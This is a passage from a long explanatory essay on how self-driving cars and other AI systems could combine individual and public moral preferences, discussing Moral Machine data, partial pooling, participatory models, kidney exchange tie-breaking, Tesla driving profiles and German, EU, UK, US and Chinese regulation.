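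Their method also limits what a group can gain by lying. The 35 residents who want the narrow gap could claim to prefer waiting to the wide gap. This would raise the narrow gap's chance only from 26% to 28%, and the chance of waiting, which they like least, would rise from 30% to 52%.

Some researchers would avoid combining choices into a single answer. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) sets out conditions for choosing a few rankings that fairly represent a larger set. A program that gives advice could present several views, but a self-driving car passing a cyclist has to choose one distance to keep.

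Choosing among these methods is partly a moral decision. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that weighting by population, protecting the worst-off, choosing at random and letting users decide reflect different priorities. It adds that high-stakes uses may need public participation or an institution to justify the choice. For ordinary disputes about how to share the road, the angular mean looks like the best of the fixed rules, because it gives minorities more than the plain average does and still lets engineers see which weights every car will use.

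### Talking before voting

These methods all take people's views as given. Feffer and colleagues doubt that a better formula can reconcile groups whose values truly conflict, and cite earlier work suggesting that discussion combined with voting works better than voting alone. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes newer tools for this purpose, including the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that helps groups find shared positions.

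In the two-group model, discussion could have a large benefit. If it brought a 30% minority and the majority from 150 degrees apart to 90, the share of cases in dispute would fall from 83% to 50%, and the share of those disputes decided the minority's way under plain averaging would double. For example, drivers who had never cycled might learn what a close pass feels like, and cyclists might learn why drivers overtake where they do.

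The angle could also shrink because the minority gave in. A few cyclists in a room full of impatient drivers may say what the others want to hear, and the model would record this as agreement. Organisers could reduce the pressure by letting the cyclists meet separately first and by collecting final answers in private. Discussion is also too slow to include millions of people. A town could still use it to set the rule, but the participants would need to be representative of the people who didn't take part.

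### Being outvoted and being the target

Proportional methods address the complaint of people who keep losing votes, but not that of people whom the winning rule singles out for harm. Moral Machine visitors, for example, tended to spare high-status characters over low-status ones and fit characters over unfit ones. A car that hit a homeless man because of his low status would be following a rule under which his life counts for less than an executive's.

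The averaged vector makes this worse by turning a moderate preference into an absolute one. If a car must hit one of two people who differ only in status, any positive weight on status, however small, decides who is hit. Visitors spared the high-status person 68% of the time, but the car would always do so. Following the view of one person chosen at random would bring the figure back to about 68%, which is proportional but no more acceptable to the homeless man.

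A small minority can decide some cases when choices are averaged. Suppose 95% of people give status no weight and 5% would rather save the executive. The average still gives status a small positive weight, so the 5% decide every case in which the two people are otherwise alike. This resembles how a dishonest rater can exploit a feature that nobody else cares about, except that here everyone is honest.

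The people a rule harms don't have to be a minority, and they don't have to disagree with the rule. Visitors spared women slightly more often than men, so a car that copied them would hit the man whenever everything else was equal. Some poor people may have voted to save executives, and elderly people may well want cars to save the young, so counting the people who disagree with a rule does not identify those it harms.

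One way to separate the two complaints is to ask whether the people who voted for a rule would ever be disadvantaged by it themselves. A driver who votes for narrow gaps must put up with them whenever she rides a bicycle, but an executive who votes to save executives benefits both in the car and on the pavement. Age is harder to judge this way than status or fitness. Most people are young and later old, so a rule that favours the young could treat everyone alike over a whole life. But people who are already old when the rule is adopted would be disadvantaged without having benefited from it.

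A partial remedy is to leave status, fitness and sex out of the program's feature vector, as the German ethics commission's rule against using personal features would require. Voters then cannot give these features weight directly, but they can still settle questions such as how much delay is worth a given reduction in risk. Other features, such as whether someone is crossing illegally, can still partly stand in for the missing ones.

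Leaving out a feature in this way creates a right that no vote can override. *Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws, argues that designers should give such rights priority over representation, and accepts that this would rule out a great many preferences people hold. Somebody still has to decide which rights to include. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends that researchers report who set each limit and whether it suppresses some populations more than others.

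Rights cannot settle every crash dilemma. If a car must kill one of two people, their equal right to life does not determine which one it should hit. Rights can still rule out certain reasons for choosing between them. They can do more in everyday driving, because guaranteeing every cyclist a minimum gap from passing cars does not take the same protection from anyone else.

### Does learning from each owner protect minorities?

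If every car learned from its own owner, each car would follow its owner's choices even when most people disagreed with them. A man who likes to travel slowly could do so in a town where everyone else is in a hurry. For choices that affect only the owner, this protects minorities better than any voting rule can, because nobody has to be outvoted.

The cyclist is in a different position because he meets other people's cars. In the narrow road example, squeezing past him carried eight units of risk and leaving a wide gap carried one. The table shows his average risk per pass if every driver chooses between those two options.

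| Owners who would squeeze past | Every car follows the majority | Each car follows its owner |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8 | 5.9 |
| 30% | 1 | 3.1 |

Having each car learn from its owner helps him in an inconsiderate town, because 30% of the cars still leave him room. It triples his risk in a considerate town, because the careful majority has no influence over the other cars. His own views don't affect how the cars around him behave in either town.

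Private learning also changes how prejudice affects bystanders. When the 5% who favour executives are averaged with everyone else, their preference has little weight and decides only cases that are otherwise nearly equal. If each car learned from its owner, 95% of cars would ignore status, but the rest would apply the preference at full strength and might hit two homeless people to save one executive. Cars that learn from their owners therefore need to exclude the same features and apply the same minimum gaps as cars that follow a common rule.

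## Can a system learn from both the user and the population?

A car that learns from its owner but must keep a common minimum gap already combines two sources, her choices and a rule that other people made. Designers can also combine them inside the learning program, by using the population's answers to estimate what it doesn't know about her. Or they can ask the people a system affects to train models of their own views, and let those models vote.

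### Borrowing from other people's answers

A separate model for each Moral Machine visitor predicts poorly because it has only about 14 answers to learn from. Chandak and colleagues note that earlier work made better predictions by grouping the respondents in each country. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) goes further and fits a single model to all of a country's answers, which ignores any differences between people in the same country. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* instead fits a separate model to each user. To do this, it keeps only users with far more recorded responses than usual, which leaves out nearly everyone who visited the site.

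Partial pooling is a compromise. It estimates each person's preferences from her own data and from the group's, and relies more on her own as they grow. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, applied it to the Moral Machine. Their program first translates the characters in a dilemma into 18 features, so that a female doctor counts as female and as a doctor. Each person has a weight on each feature, and the program assumes that these weights are a random draw from a bell curve around the group's average:

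person's weights ~ Normal(group's average weights, Σ)

Σ describes how much people in the group differ about each feature, and the program learns it from the data. If nearly everyone agrees about sparing humans before pets, the program predicts that a new person will too, and only a lot of evidence will change that prediction. A few answers are enough to move its estimate for jaywalkers if people disagree widely about them. Σ also describes which weights go together. People who put a high value on infants probably put a high value on pregnant women as well, so the program can use an answer about one to adjust its estimate for the other.

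To test the model, Kim and colleagues took the first 13 answers from each of 10,000 visitors. They formed groups of between 4 and 128 people, trained the model on each person's first eight answers, and had it predict the other five. Its predictions improved as the groups grew. A separate model for each person did not improve, because nobody else's answers could affect it. The partially pooled model also did better than a model with a single set of weights for the whole group. Kim and colleagues show these gains in a graph without percentages, so their exact size is unclear.

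Among 1,727 American visitors, people took longer to answer the dilemmas that were hardest for the model to predict, which suggests that the model had captured something about how they weighed the options. A program could therefore use a slow answer as a sign that someone was torn.

### How much her own answers count

A simplified formula for one weight shows how the balance shifts:

estimate = *n* / (*n* + *k*) × her own data + *k* / (*n* + *k*) × group average

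Here *n* is the number of answers she has given, and *k* is the variance of one person's answers around her own view, divided by the variance of views between people. This ratio is large when individuals answer inconsistently or the group mostly agrees. With *k* = 20, her data get a weight of 14/34, or 0.41, after 14 answers, and 100/120, or 0.83, after 100.

The next table applies this to the hurried owner on the narrow road. Judging by her own answers, she gives a weight of 0.05 to each unit of risk to the cyclist and 1 to each unit of risk to herself, while the population gives both a weight of 0.4. Waiting scores −2 in every case.

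| Her answers so far | Weight on her own data | Weight on cyclist's risk | Weight on her risk | Score for wide gap | Score for narrow gap | Car's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.80 | −3.20 | Wide gap |
| 14 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.65 | −0.90 | −2.05 | Wide gap |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.90 | −1.01 | −0.87 | Narrow gap |

The car starts out following the town's preferences and stops at her 74th answer. Of the three rows, the last best predicts what she would do but is the worst for the cyclist. Partial pooling estimates what someone thinks, not whether her view should govern a risk to somebody else. Kim and colleagues leave open how to combine people's values into one decision, and point to the voting system of Noothigattu and colleagues as a complement to their work.

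A designer can still use partial pooling for only some of the weights. The car could use it to learn how much weight the owner gives to delay, since the time is hers, and keep the weight on the cyclist's risk at a level that other people have set.

Using a bell curve means assuming that people's moral weights cluster closely around a group norm, with hardly anyone far from it. Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, doubts this and suspects that Kim and colleagues chose the curve mainly because it was practical. Sivill rebuilt the model using data from the German virtual driving experiment, in which most people spared the larger group. The rebuilt model predicted 82% of choices correctly, though a population that mostly follows one simple rule is easy to predict.

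The doubt matters most when a population has two camps. Say 70% of a town gives each unit of risk to the cyclist a weight of 0.1 and 30% gives it 1.1, so the average is 0.4. If the only options are waiting two minutes or squeezing past, anyone with a weight below 0.25 would squeeze past, so the majority would. But after 14 answers each, the formula with *k* = 20 estimates the majority's weight as 0.28. If the models then voted, they would all vote to wait, against the wishes of 70% of the town. This mistake helps the cyclist, but it could hurt him if the camps were reversed. A program that allowed for separate clusters of opinion would mostly avoid the mistake if it had enough answers to tell which cluster each person belonged to.

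### Leaving some choices to law and the rest to the user

Etzioni and Etzioni would let society decide some ethical questions and the user decide others, instead of blending data from both. In their view, legislatures and courts have already made many of the ethical decisions about driving. Individual drivers don't get to decide whether speeding, tailgating or driving away from a crash is acceptable, so a driverless car only has to obey the law. The user decides what the law leaves open, and her ethics bot can make those choices for her. Their examples include stopping for a hitchhiker and lending the car to a friend.

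Many decisions mix the two, such as how much room the bot leaves a pedestrian beyond what the law requires. Passing a cyclist could work the same way. If the law required a gap of 1.5 metres, the hurried owner's car would leave exactly that. An owner who cycles at weekends might have her car leave two metres, or wait behind the cyclist until the road widened.

On the narrow road, however, the law would leave the bot almost nothing to decide. The car could not give the bicycle the minimum gap without crossing the double line, so it would have to wait, whatever its owner wanted. She would choose only how far behind the bicycle it stayed.

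Rossi and Mattei describe a softer boundary, which a program can calculate. The program stores the user's preferences and the ethical priorities as two rankings and measures the distance between them. If the rankings are close enough, it follows the user's preferences. Otherwise, it moves down the user's ranking until it reaches an acceptable compromise.

In a simplified version, the distance could be the number of pairs of options that the two rankings order differently. The hurried owner ranks the narrow gap first, the wide gap second and waiting third. Under the population's weights, the order is the wide gap, waiting, then the narrow gap. The rankings differ on two of the three pairs. If the limit is one pair, the car is not allowed to simply follow her ranking. It instead takes her second choice, the wide gap, which is also the population's favourite.

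This is more flexible than a fixed legal minimum, but somebody has to choose how much disagreement to tolerate, and a generous limit would still let her squeeze past. Rossi and Mattei describe another system with a setting that moves smoothly between following the user's rewards and following constraints learned from examples. They illustrate it with parents who show a film recommender what their children may watch. A family can reasonably loosen that setting as the children grow up, but an owner who could loosen the setting that protects cyclists would have the same kind of control that the Ethical Knob gives.

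### When the law is silent, outdated or unjust

Etzioni and Etzioni trust the bot with whatever the law leaves open because, they argue, society has ruled, "rightly or wrongly", that those choices are not significantly harmful. But a gap in the law is often not a ruling. Lawmakers may never have considered the question, may have relied on drivers' common sense, or may have left out a rule because nobody could enforce it. A police officer can hardly measure the distance between a moving car and a bicycle, whereas a self-driving car can record it on every pass. So the lack of a minimum passing distance for human drivers doesn't mean the legislature has decided that a close pass by software is harmless.

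Outdated laws are a smaller problem for the scheme in principle. Etzioni and Etzioni note that societies keep changing what they regulate, and they would accept special rules for driverless cars, such as a higher speed limit in a lane of their own. Until a law is changed, though, the cars must follow it. If the specialists who favoured overtaking across the double line are right, these cars would meanwhile delay traffic and unsettle cyclists on every such road.

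An unjust law damages the scheme more if it requires a wrong than if it only allows one. If the law lets cars pass within 30 centimetres of a bicycle, a considerate owner can still tell her car to leave more room, though the cyclist then depends on her kindness. If the law bans crossing a double line, even to avoid a rider who has fallen in the road, she can't tell her car to cross it. A human driver would cross the line and explain herself later. The Etzionis' car can't do this, because they want cars that break the law taken off the road. Lawmakers would need to write into the law the exceptions that drivers now make for themselves.

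### When small choices add up

The division also assumes that a choice that does little harm can safely be left to individuals. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* that some decisions, such as which advertisements to show online, are each too trivial to put to a human but together matter a great deal morally.

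Passing a cyclist is a decision of this kind. On the narrow road, squeezing past has about a one in 12.5 million chance of killing him, a risk no court would call significant. But a million cars that each pass two cyclists a week make 104 million passes a year. Those passes would kill about eight cyclists a year if every car squeezed past, compared with about one cyclist and one passenger if every car left a wide gap.

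No owner in this fleet has done anything that would draw legal attention, so the test of "significantly harmful" has to apply to the owners' choices taken together. A regulator could limit the average risk across the fleet, but a limit of two units of risk to the cyclist per pass would still let one owner in seven pass closely if the others left plenty of room. A minimum gap on every pass protects the cyclist whichever car he meets.

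### Letting the people affected build the rule

If law and population data both leave out some of the people at risk, designers can consult those people directly. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) did this in *WeBuildAI* with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food from shops and has volunteers deliver it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its staff chose the recipient of each donation by hand, and a dispatcher could handle 100 or more donations on a busy day. Staff tended to pick whichever organisations came to mind, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. They were unsure how to balance a fairer split against the longer drives it might mean for volunteers.

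Over a year, 23 people took part: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. Fifteen finished every session. Each person first compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, which differed in travel time, poverty rate, when they last received a donation and five other factors. A program learned from the answers how much weight the person gave each factor. Participants could then write their own scoring rule by giving points to each factor. Thirteen of them also answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain the learned model.

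Lee and colleagues tested both kinds of model on 50 new comparisons. Among the 14 people with complete results, the learned models predicted a median of 88% of answers correctly and an average of 83%. Their accuracy was at least 90% for half of these people, but the lowest was 56%. The handwritten rules averaged 78%, but were much more accurate than the learned models for the two people whose answers the learned models predicted worst. These results are far better than those for individual Moral Machine users, probably because these participants answered more questions about fewer factors and had thought hard about them.

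Participants then chose which model would represent them, and ten of the 15 picked the learned one. One man picked his own rule, although it predicted 76% of his answers and the learned model predicted 90%, because he believed that policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case reactions. A staff member noticed that her written rule favoured poor neighbourhoods while her comparisons favoured short journeys. She chose the model based on her comparisons, which she considered more realistic. Neither person had a single "real" view to measure, and letting them see both versions and decide seems better than having an engineer decide for them.

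For each donation, every model ranks the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. All but one participant thought votes should depend on a person's role. On average, they gave the staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Only three staff members shared the staff's votes, so each one's model counted about five times as much as the model of someone from a recipient organisation. The program shows the 12 highest-ranked recipients to a dispatcher, who makes the final choice.

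Lee and colleagues ran the system on records of 1,760 past donations. The half of the organisations that received the least got about 20% of the donations, up from 5% under the human dispatchers. The Gini index, which runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 100 (one recipient gets everything), fell from 68 to 42. The median journey also shortened, from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

Greater equality alone is not much of an achievement, because choosing recipients at random brought the index down to 32. Where the food went reflects the participants' values more clearly. The median poverty rate in the areas served rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, while random choice would have reflected the recipients as a whole. These results come from simulations, before the charity had used the system to allocate food.

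### Who was still missing

The people who eat the food did not take part. The charity had no contact details for them, and Lee and colleagues thought the recipients knew too little about the deliveries to judge the trade-offs, so staff at the pantries and shelters spoke for them. Nearly all the participants were white. A town would have a similar problem if it asked a cycling club how cars should pass cyclists, because the club's members may ride very differently from someone who cycles to a night shift.

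Taking part mostly increased people's trust in the charity, but one volunteer lost some trust when she saw that the staff gave little weight to poverty and income. The staff learned that volunteers cared less about driving time than the staff had assumed. Both learned something true, which is a reason to show people one another's models even when it causes friction.

Larger groups would be harder to organise. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people tire of repeated consultations that change nothing. It suggests combining local autonomy with common guidelines, as when a town adds to a national minimum gap. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests a Borda vote like the charity's for AI systems assembled from many contributors' models, but does not build one.

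*What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* uses school assignment to argue that participation based on individual preferences may hold back social justice. A panel that compares ways of passing a cyclist can only rank the ways it is shown. If most members would rather have a cycle lane, no number of pairwise comparisons will reveal that preference, so organisers also need to let people object to the question.

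### Preferences that only break ties

Freedman and colleagues gave public preferences a much smaller role. Some patients who need a kidney have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible. In a kidney exchange, two such pairs can swap, with each donor giving to the other's patient. Longer swaps are also possible. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants, and often several sets tie.

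The researchers first asked 100 online workers which facts about patients should count. Age, health-related habits, and general health came top, and the researchers kept only those three. They then described eight types of patient, who varied in age (30 or 70), drinking (rare or heavy), and whether they had skin cancer in remission. Another 289 online workers judged all 28 possible pairs. They chose the healthy young patient who rarely drank in 94% of the pairs that included that patient. For the old heavy drinker with cancer in remission, the figure was 6%.

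A program used these answers to calculate one weight for each type of patient. The algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then chooses the solution with the highest total weight among those that reach that number. The weights therefore can't reduce the number of transplants. Freedman and colleagues set this limit because they had only asked people to choose between one patient and another, so they had no evidence that people would save two favoured patients instead of three others.

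Breaking ties with the weights still made a big difference to who found a match. In simulations of five years of matching, about 62% of patients found a match with or without the weights. But with them, the most favoured type of patient found a match nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of the change was among patients with hard-to-match combinations of blood types, for whom kidneys are scarce.

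The exact weights hardly mattered. Replacing the original weights, which ranged from 1 down to 0.003, with evenly spaced ones from 1 to 0.993 gave nearly the same matches. When preferences only break ties, designers can mostly avoid the question of how strongly people feel, which is a major difficulty when they average vectors. But the order still has to be right, and people often change their answers about closely matched patients.

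Freedman and colleagues advise against using their weights in a real exchange. The online workers may not represent the public, and they had no expert advice on matters such as the outlook for someone with cancer in remission. Patients, donors and surgeons were not involved. The charity's method does more to involve the people affected, but the kidney method better limits the damage from a mistaken preference. A designer could combine the two by having the people affected build the models and using the models only to choose between options that are equally good on some agreed measure.

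Cars would need a looser definition of a tie, because two manoeuvres almost never carry exactly the same risk. In a kidney exchange, equal totals are common because patients are counted in whole numbers. Engineers would have to decide how large a difference in risk to ignore. The larger that difference, the more choices would depend on the public's preferences and the less the car would do to reduce harm.

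### Matching the source to the choice

| Choice | Best source | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Route, cabin temperature, patience in traffic | The user, with the population's answers filling in at first | The consequences fall mostly on her, and partial pooling gives a sensible start |
| How dangerous a close pass is | Crash records from many drivers | This is a question of fact, and one person's driving is too little evidence |
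| Minimum gap from a cyclist | Law, made with the people at risk | Other people bear the danger, and small risks add up across a fleet |
| Extra room beyond the minimum | The user, starting from a considerate default | She gives up her own time, as long as the extra room endangers nobody else |
| Sharing a burden or benefit within a community | Models built by the people affected | They know the local trade-offs and have to live with the result |
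| Options that are nearly equal in harm | The population's preferences, leaving out features such as status | A mistaken preference costs less here than when it can override safety |

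## What do cars on the road and traffic laws do now?

Cars already on the road learn mostly from many drivers, though not from a fair sample of them. *Self-driving but guided by people* (Reed, Houghton and colleagues, 2023) describes a common method in which developers repeatedly expose a learning program to road scenarios until it connects what the car perceives with the correct way to drive. For now, it is mainly the manufacturer who decides beforehand which driving is correct.

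### Which drivers do the makers copy?

In 2018 researchers at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, described ChauffeurNet, a program they had trained on 30 million examples of expert driving. Copying the experts was not enough, so the researchers added invented examples in which the car had strayed from its path. They also penalised the program for collisions and for leaving the road, using penalties they chose themselves.

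Tesla can collect video from its customers' cars, so it has far more driving to choose from. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, staff graded clips of human driving, and Musk told them to look for what a five-star Uber driver would do. This should filter out much of the tailgating and road rage that the Etzionis feared a car would copy from the crowd. But an Uber driver's rating comes from passengers, so a driver who passes cyclists smoothly but much too closely can still have five stars.

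Some makers also put fixed rules on top of what the car has learned. In 2017 Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to many carmakers, published a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One of them gives the minimum distance to the vehicle in front:

distance = *vr* + ½*ar*² + (*v* + *ar*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

Here *v* is the car's speed, *u* is the speed of the vehicle in front, and *r* is the car's reaction time. The car might accelerate at up to *a* before it reacts, and then brakes at *b* or harder. *B* is the hardest that the vehicle in front could brake. Suppose both are travelling at 50 km/h, *r* is half a second, and *a*, *b* and *B* are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The minimum distance is then about 23 metres. If the engineers assume that the vehicle in front will never brake harder than 6 metres per second squared, the minimum distance falls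 to about 19 metres.

The formula doesn't determine which braking assumption to use. A smaller gap lets the car keep up with traffic, but it puts the people in both vehicles at risk if someone brakes harder than the engineers assumed.

### What can the driver choose?

Driving profiles are personal ethics settings, although manufacturers don't call them that. One of Tesla's early profiles, Assertive, followed other cars more closely and could roll through stop signs. At an all-way stop, the car could cross at up to 5.6 miles per hour if it detected nobody nearby. In 2022, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars and disabled the feature with a software update, though it knew of no crashes caused by it. The drivers had chosen the profile, and many human drivers also roll through stop signs, but the law still required a full stop.

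NHTSA has been less decisive about "Mad Max", a profile that appeared in October 2025. Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode* reports that Tesla describes it as faster than the "Hurry" profile, with more frequent lane changes. NHTSA asked Tesla for information and said, in a statement quoted by Carrier Management (2025), that the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the car and obeying traffic laws.

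Earlier that month, the agency had opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. By December it had 80 reports. In its letter to Tesla that month, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked about red lights, wrong-way driving and the misuse of turning lanes, but didn't mention Mad Max or any other speed profile. In February 2026 Tesla got a second extension to reply, according to Electrek (2026). Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported in April that the agency and Tesla had met several times about the violations. The agency doesn't seem to have ruled publicly on the profile.

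Holding the driver responsible is reasonable if she chose the profile and can brake, but it doesn't work for a robotaxi. In September 2026 a petitioner asked NHTSA to investigate Tesla's robotaxis for exceeding the limit in active school zones, the same offence that the Etzionis worried an owner might teach her car. NHTSA's record, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and lists four reported incidents and no crashes. The agency opened a review in October to decide whether to grant the petition.

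### Europe's dispute over speeding

In Europe, Tesla let drivers set a "speed offset", the percentage by which the car could exceed the limit. The maximum was 50%, or 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, according to UA.News' *Tesla limits speeding for driver-assistance system in Europe*. At 45 km/h, a car's kinetic energy and braking distance are both 2.25 times what they are at 30. The driver saves time, but much of the added danger falls on people outside the car.

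The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety organisation, argued in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) that Tesla's speed offset function was unlawful. In November the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved changes that Tesla had requested. The maximum offset fell from 50% to 10%, as Afonso reported in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026), and the offset now returns to zero whenever the car starts.

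The reset may matter as much as the lower maximum, because people tend to keep the setting they already have. A driver who wants her car to speed must now choose that setting on every trip. At 33 km/h in a 30 zone, the car still has 21% more kinetic energy than at the limit.

European governments disagree about whether even that is acceptable. Lautier reports in *Tesla : fini le pilote automatique à 150 km/h* that Germany would accept a 10% offset if Tesla also dropped the name "Full Self-Driving", and that France objects to speeding in towns. A Belgian pedestrian safety group had found the car speeding on 55% of the 30 km/h stretches it tested. Sweden wants no offset at all, and already did when InsideEVs published *Tesla FSD Finally Reached Europe. Now Speed Limits May Slow Its Expansion*. The member states may vote on EU-wide approval on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

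### Germany's rules for unavoidable harm

Germany regulates driverless cars much more closely. Its rules go back to the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017). The transport minister appointed the commission's 14 members, who included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, the president of a motoring club and a Catholic bishop. None came from an organisation for cyclists or pedestrians.

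The commission puts human life ahead of animals and property. If an accident is unavoidable, it strictly prohibits distinguishing between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits "offsetting" victims, or sacrificing one person to save several. But it says general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

The commission knew that the last two rules are hard to reconcile. It began from a 2006 judgment by Germany's constitutional court, which barred the state from shooting down a hijacked plane to save people on the ground because this would treat the innocent passengers as mere instruments. A programmer, however, doesn't know who the victims will be. If the program lowers everyone's risk equally, it is in everyone's interest, even that of the person who eventually dies, much as compulsory vaccination can be in the interest of the few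 people it harms. A commission member defends reducing casualties on these grounds in an interview published by TUM, *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*.

The commission still refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person for several. It thought the answer might differ when all of them are already in danger, but its members could not agree and asked for more research.

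I find the vaccination argument weaker for cars than it first appears, because commuters and children on foot don't face equal risks. Gogoll and Müller's case for a mandatory rule has the same gap. The vaccination argument works better for a choice between two groups of pedestrians, where most people could as easily be in either group.

In 2021 Germany's parliament wrote part of this into the Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909). A driverless car must have a system that avoids and reduces harm and gives human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one life or another, the system may not weigh people by their personal characteristics. Parliament left out the ban on offsetting, but it also didn't require cars to save the larger number. The manufacturer therefore largely decides whether a car should hit one person or five,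 subject to approval by the federal motor authority.

A 2022 decree, also published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, adds that a car may not put the protection of its occupants above that of people outside it. This rules out the egoistic position on the Ethical Knob. That rule alone would still allow an altruistic position, but neither the decree nor the Act gives the owner a knob. The Act does require manufacturers to let owners choose how the car stores and transmits their data. Passengers can also switch off the driving system at any time, and the car then brings itself to a safe stop.

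### Who decides when the car is stuck?

The Act also has a procedure for cases that the Etzionis' scheme could not handle, where a car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as by crossing a double line to get round a fallen rider. The car must stop in a safe place and turn on its hazard lights. It then sends a proposed manoeuvre, with the data needed to judge it, to a "technical supervisor", a qualified person who may be far away. The supervisor approves the manoeuvre if it would not endanger traffic. If the supervisor orders a different manoeuvre that would endanger somebody, the car must not carry it out.

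A trained stranger therefore makes the decision, rather than the owner, the passenger or a majority. This arrangement probably wouldn't help with the slow cyclist on the narrow road, because a car can legally keep driving behind him.

Most of the German rules concern situations that are much more common than crash dilemmas.

| Conduct of a driverless car in Germany | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Speed | Keep to the limit, and adjust near schools, bus stops and narrow stretches |
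| Overtaking a cyclist | Leave at least 1.5 metres in towns and 2 metres elsewhere, under the general traffic code |
| Giving way | Keep more than three seconds from a collision with anyone who has priority, or document a safety case for less |
| Carrying standing or unbelted passengers | Normally accelerate at no more than 2.4 metres per second squared |

At 20 km/h, a cyclist covers about 17 metres in three seconds. If a car pulled out when the cyclist was 10 metres away, it would save its passenger a short wait but leave the cyclist less than two seconds to react. This requirement will affect far more people than the rule for choosing between lives.

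For now, though, Germany's detailed crash rule affects few people because hardly any cars have to follow it. In February 2026, the trade association Bitkom complained in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* that the move from trials to regular service had stalled.

### Rules elsewhere

The EU's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles contains the same two bans, on weighing personal characteristics and on ranking people outside the car below those inside. It gives owners no say over either. Two years earlier, the European Commission had published an expert group's advice, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020). Its lead author had also led the American surveys on which cars people would buy. According to Reed and colleagues, its 20 recommendations cover privacy, fairness and responsibility as well as safety. The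 first is that automated vehicles should cause less harm than conventional driving. The group also wanted careful thought about when a car might be allowed to break a traffic rule.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has no rule for crash dilemmas and doesn't create a setting that lets each user decide how a car weighs lives. It requires the government to publish safety principles under which self-driving cars will be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, a higher standard than average driving. Ministers must consult organisations that represent road users, among others, and put the principles before Parliament. In 2025 the government asked for evidence on what the principles should contain, and was aiming to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

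The United States has no federal rule on whom a car should protect in a crash. States write the traffic laws, and NHTSA mostly acts after cars are on sale, through investigations and recalls. Manufacturers can therefore offer profiles until NHTSA finds a safety defect. In China, Shenzhen's 2022 regulations punish the driver for a traffic offence, or the owner or manager if the car was driving itself without a driver. These regulations cover who is responsible for what the car does, and leave how it weighs risks to other rules.

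None of these laws bases its crash rule on a poll. The German ban on considering age conflicts with the choices of Moral Machine visitors, who strongly favoured the young. The ban matches what most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted, but the commission decided on it three years before they published their study.

### Is a law a way of combining people's choices?

In a broad sense, traffic laws come from many people, because citizens choose representatives who then vote on a single rule. The German commission wanted this kind of process to settle conflicts between safety and freedom. It denied that safety always comes first, and regarded even an aggressive driving style as a choice that a free person might make, though an unreasonable one.

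Elections, though, measure moral preferences very crudely. Someone who votes for a party because of its pension policy reveals nothing about how much room she would leave a cyclist. A survey with a few well-chosen comparisons would reveal much more. The German rules reflect the arguments of 14 appointed people at least as much as voters' opinions.

Unlike an average, a legislature can give a feature such as status a weight of exactly zero, even if a few people want cars to favour executives. It can also leave a question open, as Parliament did with whether to save five people or one. An averaged vector produces a choice for every case, including those on which people are deeply divided.

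Lawmakers can also change the options, whereas a survey respondent who dislikes both a 50% speed offset and a ban can only pick the one she dislikes less. Germany said what it would accept, and Tesla lowered the maximum offset before the vote. But bargaining can favour the powerful. Germany has far more influence over a carmaker than Estonia, and cyclists have no say unless a government speaks for them.

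The EU's voting rule counts both countries and people. Approval needs 15 of the 27 member states, and those states must contain 65% of the EU's population. Ten countries already accept the Dutch approval of Tesla's system, but they contain only about 14% of the population. Adding Germany would raise that share to about 33%. Italy has also promised its support, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), and its vote would raise the share to about 46%. Tesla would still need three more countries that together contain about 19% of the population.

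Majority preferences in a legislature can also form a cycle. Most members may prefer rule A for how cars pass cyclists to rule B, most may prefer B to C, and most may prefer C to A. If members vote on A against B and then put the winner against C, C wins. If they start with B against C and put the winner against A, A wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore decides which rule is adopted, even though every member votes honestly.

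The same minority can also lose repeatedly in parliament, as it can under an averaged rule. Constitutional rights give that minority some protection, and it can campaign to change the law. Children can't vote, but a parent or a road safety group can tell lawmakers about a dangerous crossing that no survey covered.

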